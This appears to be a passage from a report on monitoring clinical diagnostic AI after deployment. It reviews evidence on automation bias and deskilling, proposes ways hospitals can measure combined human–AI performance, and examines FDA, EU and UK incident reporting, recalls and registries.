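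Readers correctly dismissed 39% of the AI's false alarms when they used the AI, up from 21% without it, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. A likely reason is that the AI displayed a score for each suspicious spot, starting at 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without the AI, and two did with it, perhaps because they found a score of 35 reassuring.

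False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without the AI's marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans that the AI had wrongly marked as unremarkable when they couldn't see the marks, and 23% when they could. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

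These tests all contain far more AI errors than ordinary work does, so they can't show whether AI does more harm than good overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used mammograms from 150 women, readers were more accurate on average with AI than without it.

### Studies that found little bias

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much less harm. In this randomised trial, pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. Pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 cases (0.2%).

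The figure is low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. It gave a wrong answer in 120 of the 5,264 cases, and in at least 81 of those the pathologists had been wrong on their own. They had therefore been right in at most 39, and they switched to a wrong diagnosis in 12 of these, or at least 31%. That is close to the rate in experiments with planted errors. If the AI's error rate rose unnoticed from 2.3% to 10% and the pathologists kept following it as before, the number of such mistakes would also roughly quadruple.

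Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six answers. The errors lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all six cases, so the loss on the three affected cases may have been about twice as large. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

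*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, by contrast, studied a chatbot that assisted real consultations and looked for signs that doctors had copied its assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the comparison did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

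The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital therefore has to measure its own rate of automation bias rather than rely on one from someone else's experiment.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

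Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial called ACCEPT. The system automatically switched on for some days and off for others, at random. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did both sets of examinations.

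| | Examinations | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6.0-point drop on days without AI has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Workload is a stronger objection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than before. Hurried doctors might miss more, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a possible confounder but do not adjust for it.

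Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. However, the adjustment only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. People from the waiting list may have been healthier in ways the records don't show.

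Before-and-after designs also cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the periods short, and that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months for other reasons. But by the same reasoning, it is hard to believe that three months with AI eroded skills built up over an average of 27 years. It seems more likely that the doctors became less attentive, because they had come to rely on the AI or because they were busier.

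The results on AI days don't show which explanation is right. An earlier randomised trial of the same device found a relative increase in detection of about 20%, which would have raised the old rate of 28.4% to about 34%. The centres' detection rate with AI was only 25.3%. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI. This could have happened because doctors were rushed, because patients had fewer adenomas, or because reliance on AI had made doctors less careful whether or not they were using it.

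The drop was also larger for the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than for the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall, although they did only about a quarter of the later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain the large falls at centres with high initial rates, and it could also apply to individual doctors.

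In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious when answering letters to the journal, calling the study hypothesis-generating and saying it was not designed to give definitive conclusions.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its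 rate before.

This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over the study could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also note that when the Polish doctors' unaided work was measured, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect in Poland, if real, may therefore be a temporary drop in attention that disappears once the AI is gone. That would only partly reassure a health system that intends to keep using the AI.

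A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years, and its doctors worked both with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in the doctors' unaided detection. But the study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI had 31 invasive cancers, compared with 16 in those examined with it. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. Such differences could also have affected the comparison of detection rates. In a Polish study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those trained with AI did better afterwards than those trained without it.

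Overall, the evidence that clinicians follow wrong suggestions is much stronger than the evidence that they lose their skills.

### What a monitor of the AI alone would miss

Suppose a reader always accepts the AI's correct flags and rescues some of the cancers it misses. If s is the AI's sensitivity and r is the share of its misses that the reader rescues, then

sensitivity of the pair = s + (1 − s) × r

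Suppose the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and the share of its misses that readers catch falls from 50% to 20% as they come to trust it.

| AI's sensitivity | Misses rescued | Pair's sensitivity | Cancers on which reader and AI agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 20% | 92% | 98% |
| 80% | 20% | 84% | 96% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of cancers that both the AI and the reader miss rises from 5 to 16 in every 100. Someone who monitored only the AI would see its sensitivity fall by ten points, assume that readers still caught half of the cancers it missed, and estimate the pair's sensitivity at 90% instead of 84%. In the third row, the AI has not changed, so even perfect monitoring of the AI would detect nothing.

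Agreement with the AI is misleading here because it rises from 95% to 96%, which a manager might take as a sign that the AI had improved. The number of overrides is just as misleading, since it falls from 5 in every 100 cancers to 4.

In practice, readers also reject some correct flags. If a is the share of correct flags they accept, the first term becomes s × a, and the monitor has to track both a and r.

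### Recording the reader's opinion first

A hospital can require readers to enter a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's answer. The record then shows how often the AI changed a reader's mind and, once the diagnosis is known, whether the change was for the better. The provisional opinions also provide a running measure of unaided performance, which could reveal a loss of skill.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a version of this design with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI at least two weeks later. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. For numerical answers like these, they describe a measure called the weight of advice:

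weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A mammogram reader who first puts the chance of cancer at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. If the average weight rose over several months without the AI improving, readers would be relying on it more.

The radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls reading the images before seeing the AI's answer the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer, but the evidence that it works is weak. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error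 more persuasive*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they gave their own opinion first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. The two rates measure slightly different things, and with 180 cases each, the gap could easily be due to chance. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates.

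So recording opinions first is mainly useful for monitoring. It gives up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, because nobody can skip the unaided reading. It raises few ethical problems because every patient still gets the benefit of the AI. But readers who know that the AI's answer is coming may take less care over their first opinion, which would make the record understate their unaided skill. Grampian's live study came close to this design, since the routine readers never saw Mia's output.

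### Sorting overrides by whether the AI was right

An override is useful when the AI was wrong and harmful when it was right, so a hospital should count the two separately. The two counts give it both r and a from the formula above. The ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm collected related data in live use, from about 55,000 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists and Lunit's AI. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. This suggests that the clinicians trusted the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. A count of overrides alone would not have shown whether they were right to override it.

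Recording overrides is easy if the software stores both answers, but finding out who was right is harder. Detecting a fall in the rescue rate from 50% to 20% takes only 15 cancers that the AI missed, by the sample-size formula used for London. But an AI with 90% sensitivity would take about a year to miss that many in Grampian, and those that readers also missed would appear only as interval cancers or at the next screen. Moscow's monthly review of disagreements is quicker, but it leaves out these shared misses.

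Recording who wrongly overruled the AI raises an ethical problem, because the record could be used to discipline staff. Readers who fear this have a reason to agree with the AI whenever they are in doubt. The hospital can reduce this pressure by reporting results for groups of readers, which it needs to do anyway because no single reader sees enough of the AI's misses to be assessed individually.

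### Putting known cases into routine work

A hospital can avoid waiting for diagnoses by mixing old mammograms into the daily list, including confirmed cancers that its AI missed. The share of these cancers that readers catch is a direct estimate of r. With 15 such cases a quarter, Grampian could detect the fall from 50% to 20% within three months, while adding about 0.3% to the reading workload. It would spread the cases across all readers, so the result would describe the service rather than any one person.

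The remaining cost is the software, which has to make a test case look like an ordinary one and then remove it before anyone sends a letter or books a biopsy. The cases also need replacing, because readers will remember an unusual tumour.

Readers should agree to the scheme in advance, since it deceives them about which patients are real, and the extra work must not delay anyone's result. Using cancers the AI actually missed is better than faking its output, which would teach readers to distrust the product for errors it doesn't make. Sixty test cases a year would make AI-missed cancers about five times as common in the readers' work, which might have the added benefit of keeping readers alert.

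Britain's screening programme already tests its readers on known cases through PERFORMS, and Taib and colleagues also used a test set. But these tests are separate from routine work, and people who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

### Periods without AI

A health system can measure how well clinicians work without the AI by switching it off from time to time. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

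The four Polish centres did this within ACCEPT and also randomised the days, so doctors could not save difficult patients for the AI. Comparing AI days with other days shows what the AI adds for doctors who are used to it, but can't by itself show whether those doctors have got worse. Detection on AI days was 2.9 points higher than on other days but 3.1 points lower than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. A hospital therefore needs to measure unaided performance before it introduces the AI.

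By the same sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 330 examinations without AI, assuming the old rate is known exactly. If the four centres switched the AI off for a tenth of their patients, they would reach that number in about seven months. One doctor would take far longer, since doctors in the Polish study did an average of 34 unaided examinations each after the centres introduced the AI.

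The ethical objection resembles the one to withholding risk predictions at random. If the AI raises detection by 2.9 percentage points, about ten of the 330 patients would have an adenoma missed because the AI was off. In Poland, the ethics committee waived consent for ACCEPT, partly because colonoscopy was routine both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues add that many observational studies have found no benefit from the AI, which makes it less clear that patients lose anything. Switching the AI off becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit grows. It may also become impractical where AI has replaced a human reader, because the hospital no longer has the staff to work without it.

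### Introducing AI at different times

A health system can also introduce AI at some sites months before others and compare how their results change:

effect of adoption = (change at sites that adopted) − (change at sites still waiting)

This would have largely answered the objections to the Polish study. All four centres adopted the AI within three weeks, so none was left for comparison when the screening programme stopped. If the detection rate at other centres without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, the suspension and the change in patients would probably explain four of the six points.

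The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that adoption changes, including automation bias, new work habits and the AI's own errors, but it can't separate them. It shows a loss of skill only if the adopting sites also do some work without AI. The extra work is mostly in planning, because every site has to collect the same data before any of them starts. Patients at the late sites wait longer for a tool that may help them, though few health systems can install software everywhere on one day. Drawing lots for the order in which sites start is fair and makes the comparison more reliable.

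A related design randomises sites to use AI or not. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a large colonoscopy study of this type, where the AI's benefit to adenoma detection persisted at scale. This result applies to doctors working with AI and doesn't show how skilled those doctors are without it.

Once every site has adopted the AI, no sites without it remain for comparison. The health system can partly restore the comparison by releasing each new version to a few randomly chosen sites first. It would then see how readers respond to the new version while most patients are still examined with the old one.

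## Incident reports and registries: what regulators see

When many hospitals use the same AI, a regulator can combine information that no single hospital has. Most of this information comes through vigilance systems, the legal procedures for reporting and investigating harm from medical devices on the market. These systems were developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. They handle incidents one at a time, but silent degradation shows only in the results of many patients.

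### How a report reaches the FDA

In the United States, the duty to report depends on who notices the problem and how serious it is. The table combines the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, LegalFix's copy of the regulation (*Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*), and the deadlines for manufacturers given by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
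|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 days |

A manufacturer has to report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions at all, according to the industry guide MedDeviceGuide. The hospital rules also exclude doctors' offices, so a family doctor who uses an eye-screening AI has no legal duty to report anything.

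Anyone may send the FDA a voluntary report. The agency also runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report device problems through a secure website (FDA, 2026). The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

If the AI misses a cancer on a woman's mammogram and her doctor finds it 18 months later, the FDA will hear of it only if someone at the hospital looks up the old mammogram and notices that the AI did not flag it. That person must then decide that the AI may have contributed to a serious injury and tell the manufacturer, which must agree that the case is reportable. At any of these steps, a reasonable person could conclude that nothing had malfunctioned, because an AI with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten when it is working as intended.

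*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about models that output risks. If a device predicts an 80% risk of disease for each of 100 patients and only 30 have it, the device is badly calibrated. But none of the 70 healthy patients would have a reason to file a report, and a report on any one of them would not reveal the fault, because one healthy patient with a predicted risk of 80% does not prove the device wrong.

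### What a doubling of missed cancers would look like

In the example from the first section, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% doubled the missed cancers from 80 to 160 among 100,000 women. A working AI would still have missed half of those 160, and nothing in an individual case shows whether it is one of them.

If one missed cancer in 100 leads to a report, the regulator receives 0.8 reports a year before the fall and 1.6 after it. With the error rates used for London, detecting a doubling takes about as long as it would normally take to receive eight reports, which here is ten years. If the same AI read all 2.1 million mammograms that Britain takes each year, detection would take about six months, plus the wait for the diagnoses.

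This calculation also assumes that the share of misses reported stays the same. If a newspaper story about the AI made doctors twice as likely to report a missed cancer, the regulator would see the same rise with no change in the AI. Reports would also double if twice as many hospitals bought the product. To account for that, the regulator would need to know how many mammograms the AI had read, and MAUDE doesn't include that number.

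### The 943 reports

Babic and colleagues examined MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices that the FDA authorised in those years. They linked 943 reports to their set of 823 devices. Of these reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both death reports concerned a blood glucose meter and indicated no link between the device and the death.

A bioMérieux laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and the DarioHealth glucose meter (275) together account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues caution that this does not make them bad products, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting. They also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. That can't be right as worded, because the four most-reported device types in their table account for only 82%. They may have meant fewer than 5% of devices.

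The FDA gives each type of device a three-letter code. Only two of the 943 reports are under QAS, the code for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list. None is under QDQ, the code for software that detects suspected cancers, which covers mammography products such as Transpara. The matching of reports to devices may have missed some, but any mammography AI in routine use misses cancers, so regulators can learn very little from the absence of reports about how well these products work.

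Many of the reports lack the details an investigator would need.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The paper's counts imply 65% rather than 73% in the second row, still well above the figure for all devices.) Without the date and place, nobody can check whether a cluster of errors followed a software update or came from one hospital's scanner.

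The categories can also mislead. HeartFlow's software analysed one patient's heart scan, and the patient received a negative result but later developed serious chest pain. A further scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake. By contrast, a monitoring platform with only two reports had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again.

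Some failures give nobody a reason to report them. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors find useless and begin to ignore. The doctors would probably not call this a malfunction, and no patient would be visibly injured, so the manufacturer and the FDA would never learn of it.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter if the training data or the conditions of use have changed, and check performance by patient group. This would suit a planned change, such as a new version or a new type of hospital. It would not have caught the Grampian upgrade, because Kheiron did not know about it. Babic and colleagues accept that the data can change without the manufacturer's knowledge, and suggest encouraging manufacturers to look for such changes.

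### Devices with AI and harm from AI

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of more recent reports, available in full in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Reporters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices that appear on the FDA's AI list. Some of these might concern faults unrelated to AI, such as a cracked handle or a flat battery. At least 115 of the reports, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. These are more relevant to AI failures, but software can fail without the AI being at fault. Neither figure is a count of injuries caused by AI, because the reports are not designed to establish cause.

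The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports in about three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 by November 2025. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between its system, or AI, and any injury.

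The rise is striking, but the number of operations is not given and may have grown as well. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed instruments in the wrong place. The company says the AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points. A tracking error could therefore have occurred without the AI, though the reports cannot rule out the AI as a cause.

The interpretation of incident reports can depend heavily on the manufacturer's own review. Medtronic's heart monitors were the subject of at least 16 reports of alleged failures to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the other reports to the display of data, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

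In nearly all of these examples, someone could see the problem. A surgeon notices an injured artery, and a sonographer notices when software mislabels a fetal body part, as a June 2025 report on the ultrasound product Sonio Detect alleged. Its owner, Samsung Medison, says the report does not indicate a safety issue. But when software fails to mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, the missing mark doesn't alert the radiologist to the error.

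The FDA also has fewer people to follow up. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in DIDSR, the division that developed the CUSUM tool, were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The unit that wrote policy on digital devices lost about a third of its 30 staff. A health department spokesperson said the FDA continued to recruit experts and applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

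### Recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a device that has a known problem. For software, this may only mean an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 with the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions caused 44.

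Lee and colleagues report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share among all devices cleared the same way. Reuters reported this as twice the recall rate, but the figure measures how soon recalls came, not how many devices were recalled. The share is also high partly because many AI devices were new in 2024, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months can't have a recall in its fifth year.

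Their survival analysis is a better guide because it accounts for how long each device had been on the market. It estimates that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. A device is therefore about twice as likely to be recalled in its first year as in each of the next two. Early recalls are more likely to reflect faults present at launch than gradual degradation, although a mismatch with the first hospitals' scanners would also appear early.

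Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Alternatively, their products may have more users, who find more faults. The analysis did not adjust for use.

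The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. A later study shows how much those numbers depend on the method. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for only 43 of 903 devices authorised by August 2024. They also searched MAUDE for reports on each device, and the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for field safety notices, the letters in which manufacturers tell users about a corrective action.

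| Where problems appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device with a report or notice was about ten times as likely to have been recalled as one without. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither, so the manufacturer or the FDA must have learned of the problem another way, unless the search failed to match the reports to the device. Ren and colleagues also counted reports and notices whether they came before or after the recall. A European notice may simply announce the same corrective action, in which case it could not have given an earlier warning.

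Devices missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 39% higher, but the credible interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher, so this study adds only weak support for the earlier finding on validation. Product type mattered more, with manufacturers recalling 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. Standalone products may be safer, or their faults may be harder to see. Companies can also fix a weak model in an ordinary update, and Lee and colleagues note that their study leaves out updates not labelled as recalls.

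### Trend reporting in the European Union

EU law comes closer to covering silent degradation. The Medical Device Regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. Manufacturers must report serious incidents individually, generally within 15 days. Article 88 also requires them to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if the increase is large enough to affect the balance of benefit and risk and to create a potentially unacceptable risk to health.

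The manufacturer's surveillance plan sets out how often it expects such incidents, the period over which it will count them and which statistical test it will use. Suppose it expects 20 reports of false negatives a quarter. Chance alone would produce 29 or more in only about 3% of quarters, so it could set its limit at 29. If the true rate rose by half, to 30 a quarter, the count would reach the limit in about 60% of quarters. Counting over a year, with 80 reports expected and a limit of 96, would detect the same rise about 99% of the time, but the manufacturer would not know until the end of the year.

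This is the one vigilance duty that works with rates instead of single cases, and in principle a manufacturer could meet it with a control chart. But the manufacturer counts only the incidents that users report, so it misses errors that nobody notices. It also chooses the expected rate, and the higher it sets that rate, the more incidents it takes to show an increase. If the number of scans grows by half, reports will too, so the manufacturer has to divide reports by scans to tell whether errors have become more common. A company that processes scans on its own servers can do this easily, but one whose software runs inside the hospital may not know how many scans the software has read. And if errors double in one small group of patients, the total barely changes.

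Under the regulation, manufacturers are meant to look for problems as well as respond to complaints. At the European Congress of Radiology in 2026, Hugh Harvey of the British firm Hardian Health said that manufacturers must monitor performance throughout a product's life and risk losing their CE mark, the EU's permission to sell, if they don't collect the data. DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, which reports the session, adds that manufacturers depend on hospitals for feedback and data on patients' outcomes. In the same session, Sarah Katharina Herber of the University Medical Center Mainz presented a test of three commercial products on 152 patients with confirmed lung nodules. The products detected most nodules, but in some small subgroups they misclassified 70% to 100% of the malignant ones. Manufacturers would not learn of such a result unless a hospital ran the test and shared it.

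### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic software. Providers, usually the manufacturers, will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Hospitals will have to monitor the system according to its instructions, tell the provider about risks and keep any logs they control for at least six months. For medical devices, the Act leaves most incident reporting to the device rules, so it does not create a second route for reporting missed diagnoses.

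The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to August 2028. So as of December 2026, the Medical Device Regulation is still the main source of monitoring duties for diagnostic AI in the EU.

Six months of logs would be enough to investigate a jump in the recall rate, but breast screening needs at least 39 months of records. The Act requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, so a screening service has good grounds to keep its logs longer.

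### Britain and the Royal College's guidance

New surveillance rules for manufacturers took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They require each manufacturer to run a surveillance system in proportion to the device's risk, and they shorten the usual deadline for reporting a serious incident from 30 days to 15. (The Royal College of Radiologists dates them to 1 October 2024, which is when the separate rules on software inventories began.)

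The Royal College recommends that each hospital department name a person responsible for monitoring AI and check whether staff use it as intended, whether it processes every relevant image, and whether it detects what it should. It tells hospitals to report adverse incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, for example through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the manufacturer is involved. Its definition of an adverse incident includes events that almost injured someone or that affected a diagnosis, so a missed cancer can be reportable before anyone shows that the delay caused harm.

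The guidance includes a protocol for auditing an AI that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The hospital first runs the AI silently and counts how many cases it would have added to those the radiologists found. Once the AI is live, the hospital repeats the audit to look for changes. For example, if disagreement between the AI and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, staff should review the affected cases and monitor more closely until they know the cause. By the sample-size formula used for London, detecting that rise takes about 100 cases, which a busy hospital could manage.

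The simple version of the protocol reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged. In the fuller version, experts settle disagreements between the AI and the radiologists' reports. Like Moscow's review of disagreements, neither version finds the cases that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

An example in the guidance shows why hospitals should repeat such checks after an update. One hospital ran two versions of a program that measures lung nodules on the same CT scans. The two versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison does not show which version was right, but a nodule could appear to grow between two scans only because the software was updated.

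The Royal College also keeps a registry of which British departments use which AI, so that a hospital that finds a fault can warn others. The College suggests asking suppliers whether they collect incident reports from all their sites and share them with customers. A hospital that sees an odd result could then learn whether others had seen the same.

### Assess-AI

Registries collect data on ordinary cases as well as failures, which supplies the denominator that incident reports lack. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI. AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality registry* reports that it collects the AI's results, patient demographics, examination details and data from the radiologist's report. A practice can follow its own results over time and compare them with national benchmarks.

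The share of a detector's alerts that radiologists confirm depends partly on how common the condition is, so it can differ between hospitals even when the detector performs equally well at each. Suppose two hospitals use the same brain haemorrhage detector, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity at both. Radiologists will confirm 49% of its alerts at a hospital where 5% of scans show a bleed, and 76% at a trauma centre where 15% do. A manager at the first hospital might wrongly conclude from this comparison that its detector was faulty.

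The benchmark can also fail when a fault affects every site. If a bad update lowered the detector's sensitivity everywhere on the same day, each hospital would still match the national average. To catch this, the registry would have to track the national average over time, preferably by software version. The comparison works well for faults at one site, such as those caused by a new scanner, because the other sites show how the detector normally performs.

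Assess-AI relies on the radiologist's report, so it has the same problems that arose when reports were used to check brain haemorrhage detectors. The registry would be more informative if it also received biopsy results and later diagnoses for a sample of patients. Its value also depends on how many practices take part and whether they resemble those that don't, since a department that volunteers for a quality registry is probably more careful than average. The launch announcement described plans and gave no results, so it doesn't show that the registry has caught a failing product.

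### What the FDA has asked for and commissioned

In 2025 the FDA asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed score. The FDA (2026) asked for comments on subjects including monitoring after authorisation. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. Neither the 2025 request nor the discussion paper imposes any duties.

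The FDA contract that ECRI announced in November 2026 is a more practical step. It is meant to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them. Health Data Management reported that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, did not give the contract's value or name any hospitals. The work so far is to design a method, and it is still open which devices the method will cover, whether it will use confirmed diagnoses and whether hospitals will have to take part.

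ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to AI, and says reports have begun to arrive. This gives clinicians another place to report faults they notice, but like MAUDE, it will miss those they don't. A second database may also split the few reports there are.

### Who should watch and who should pay

In comments on the August paper, groups representing American hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The Grampian case partly supports this argument, because Mia gave the hospital only a yes or no, and the team could not have reset the threshold without Kheiron's scores.

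The manufacturer, however, rarely learns which patients turned out to have cancer, because the hospital holds those records. The manufacturer also has a commercial reason not to look, since it would have to tell its customers about any fall in sensitivity it found.

Business groups accept duties after authorisation but want them to depend on risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to sharp category lines that would place very different obligations on similar devices. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This is a fair objection to monitoring every product equally, since a program that measures nodules needs closer attention than one that sorts a worklist by appointment time.

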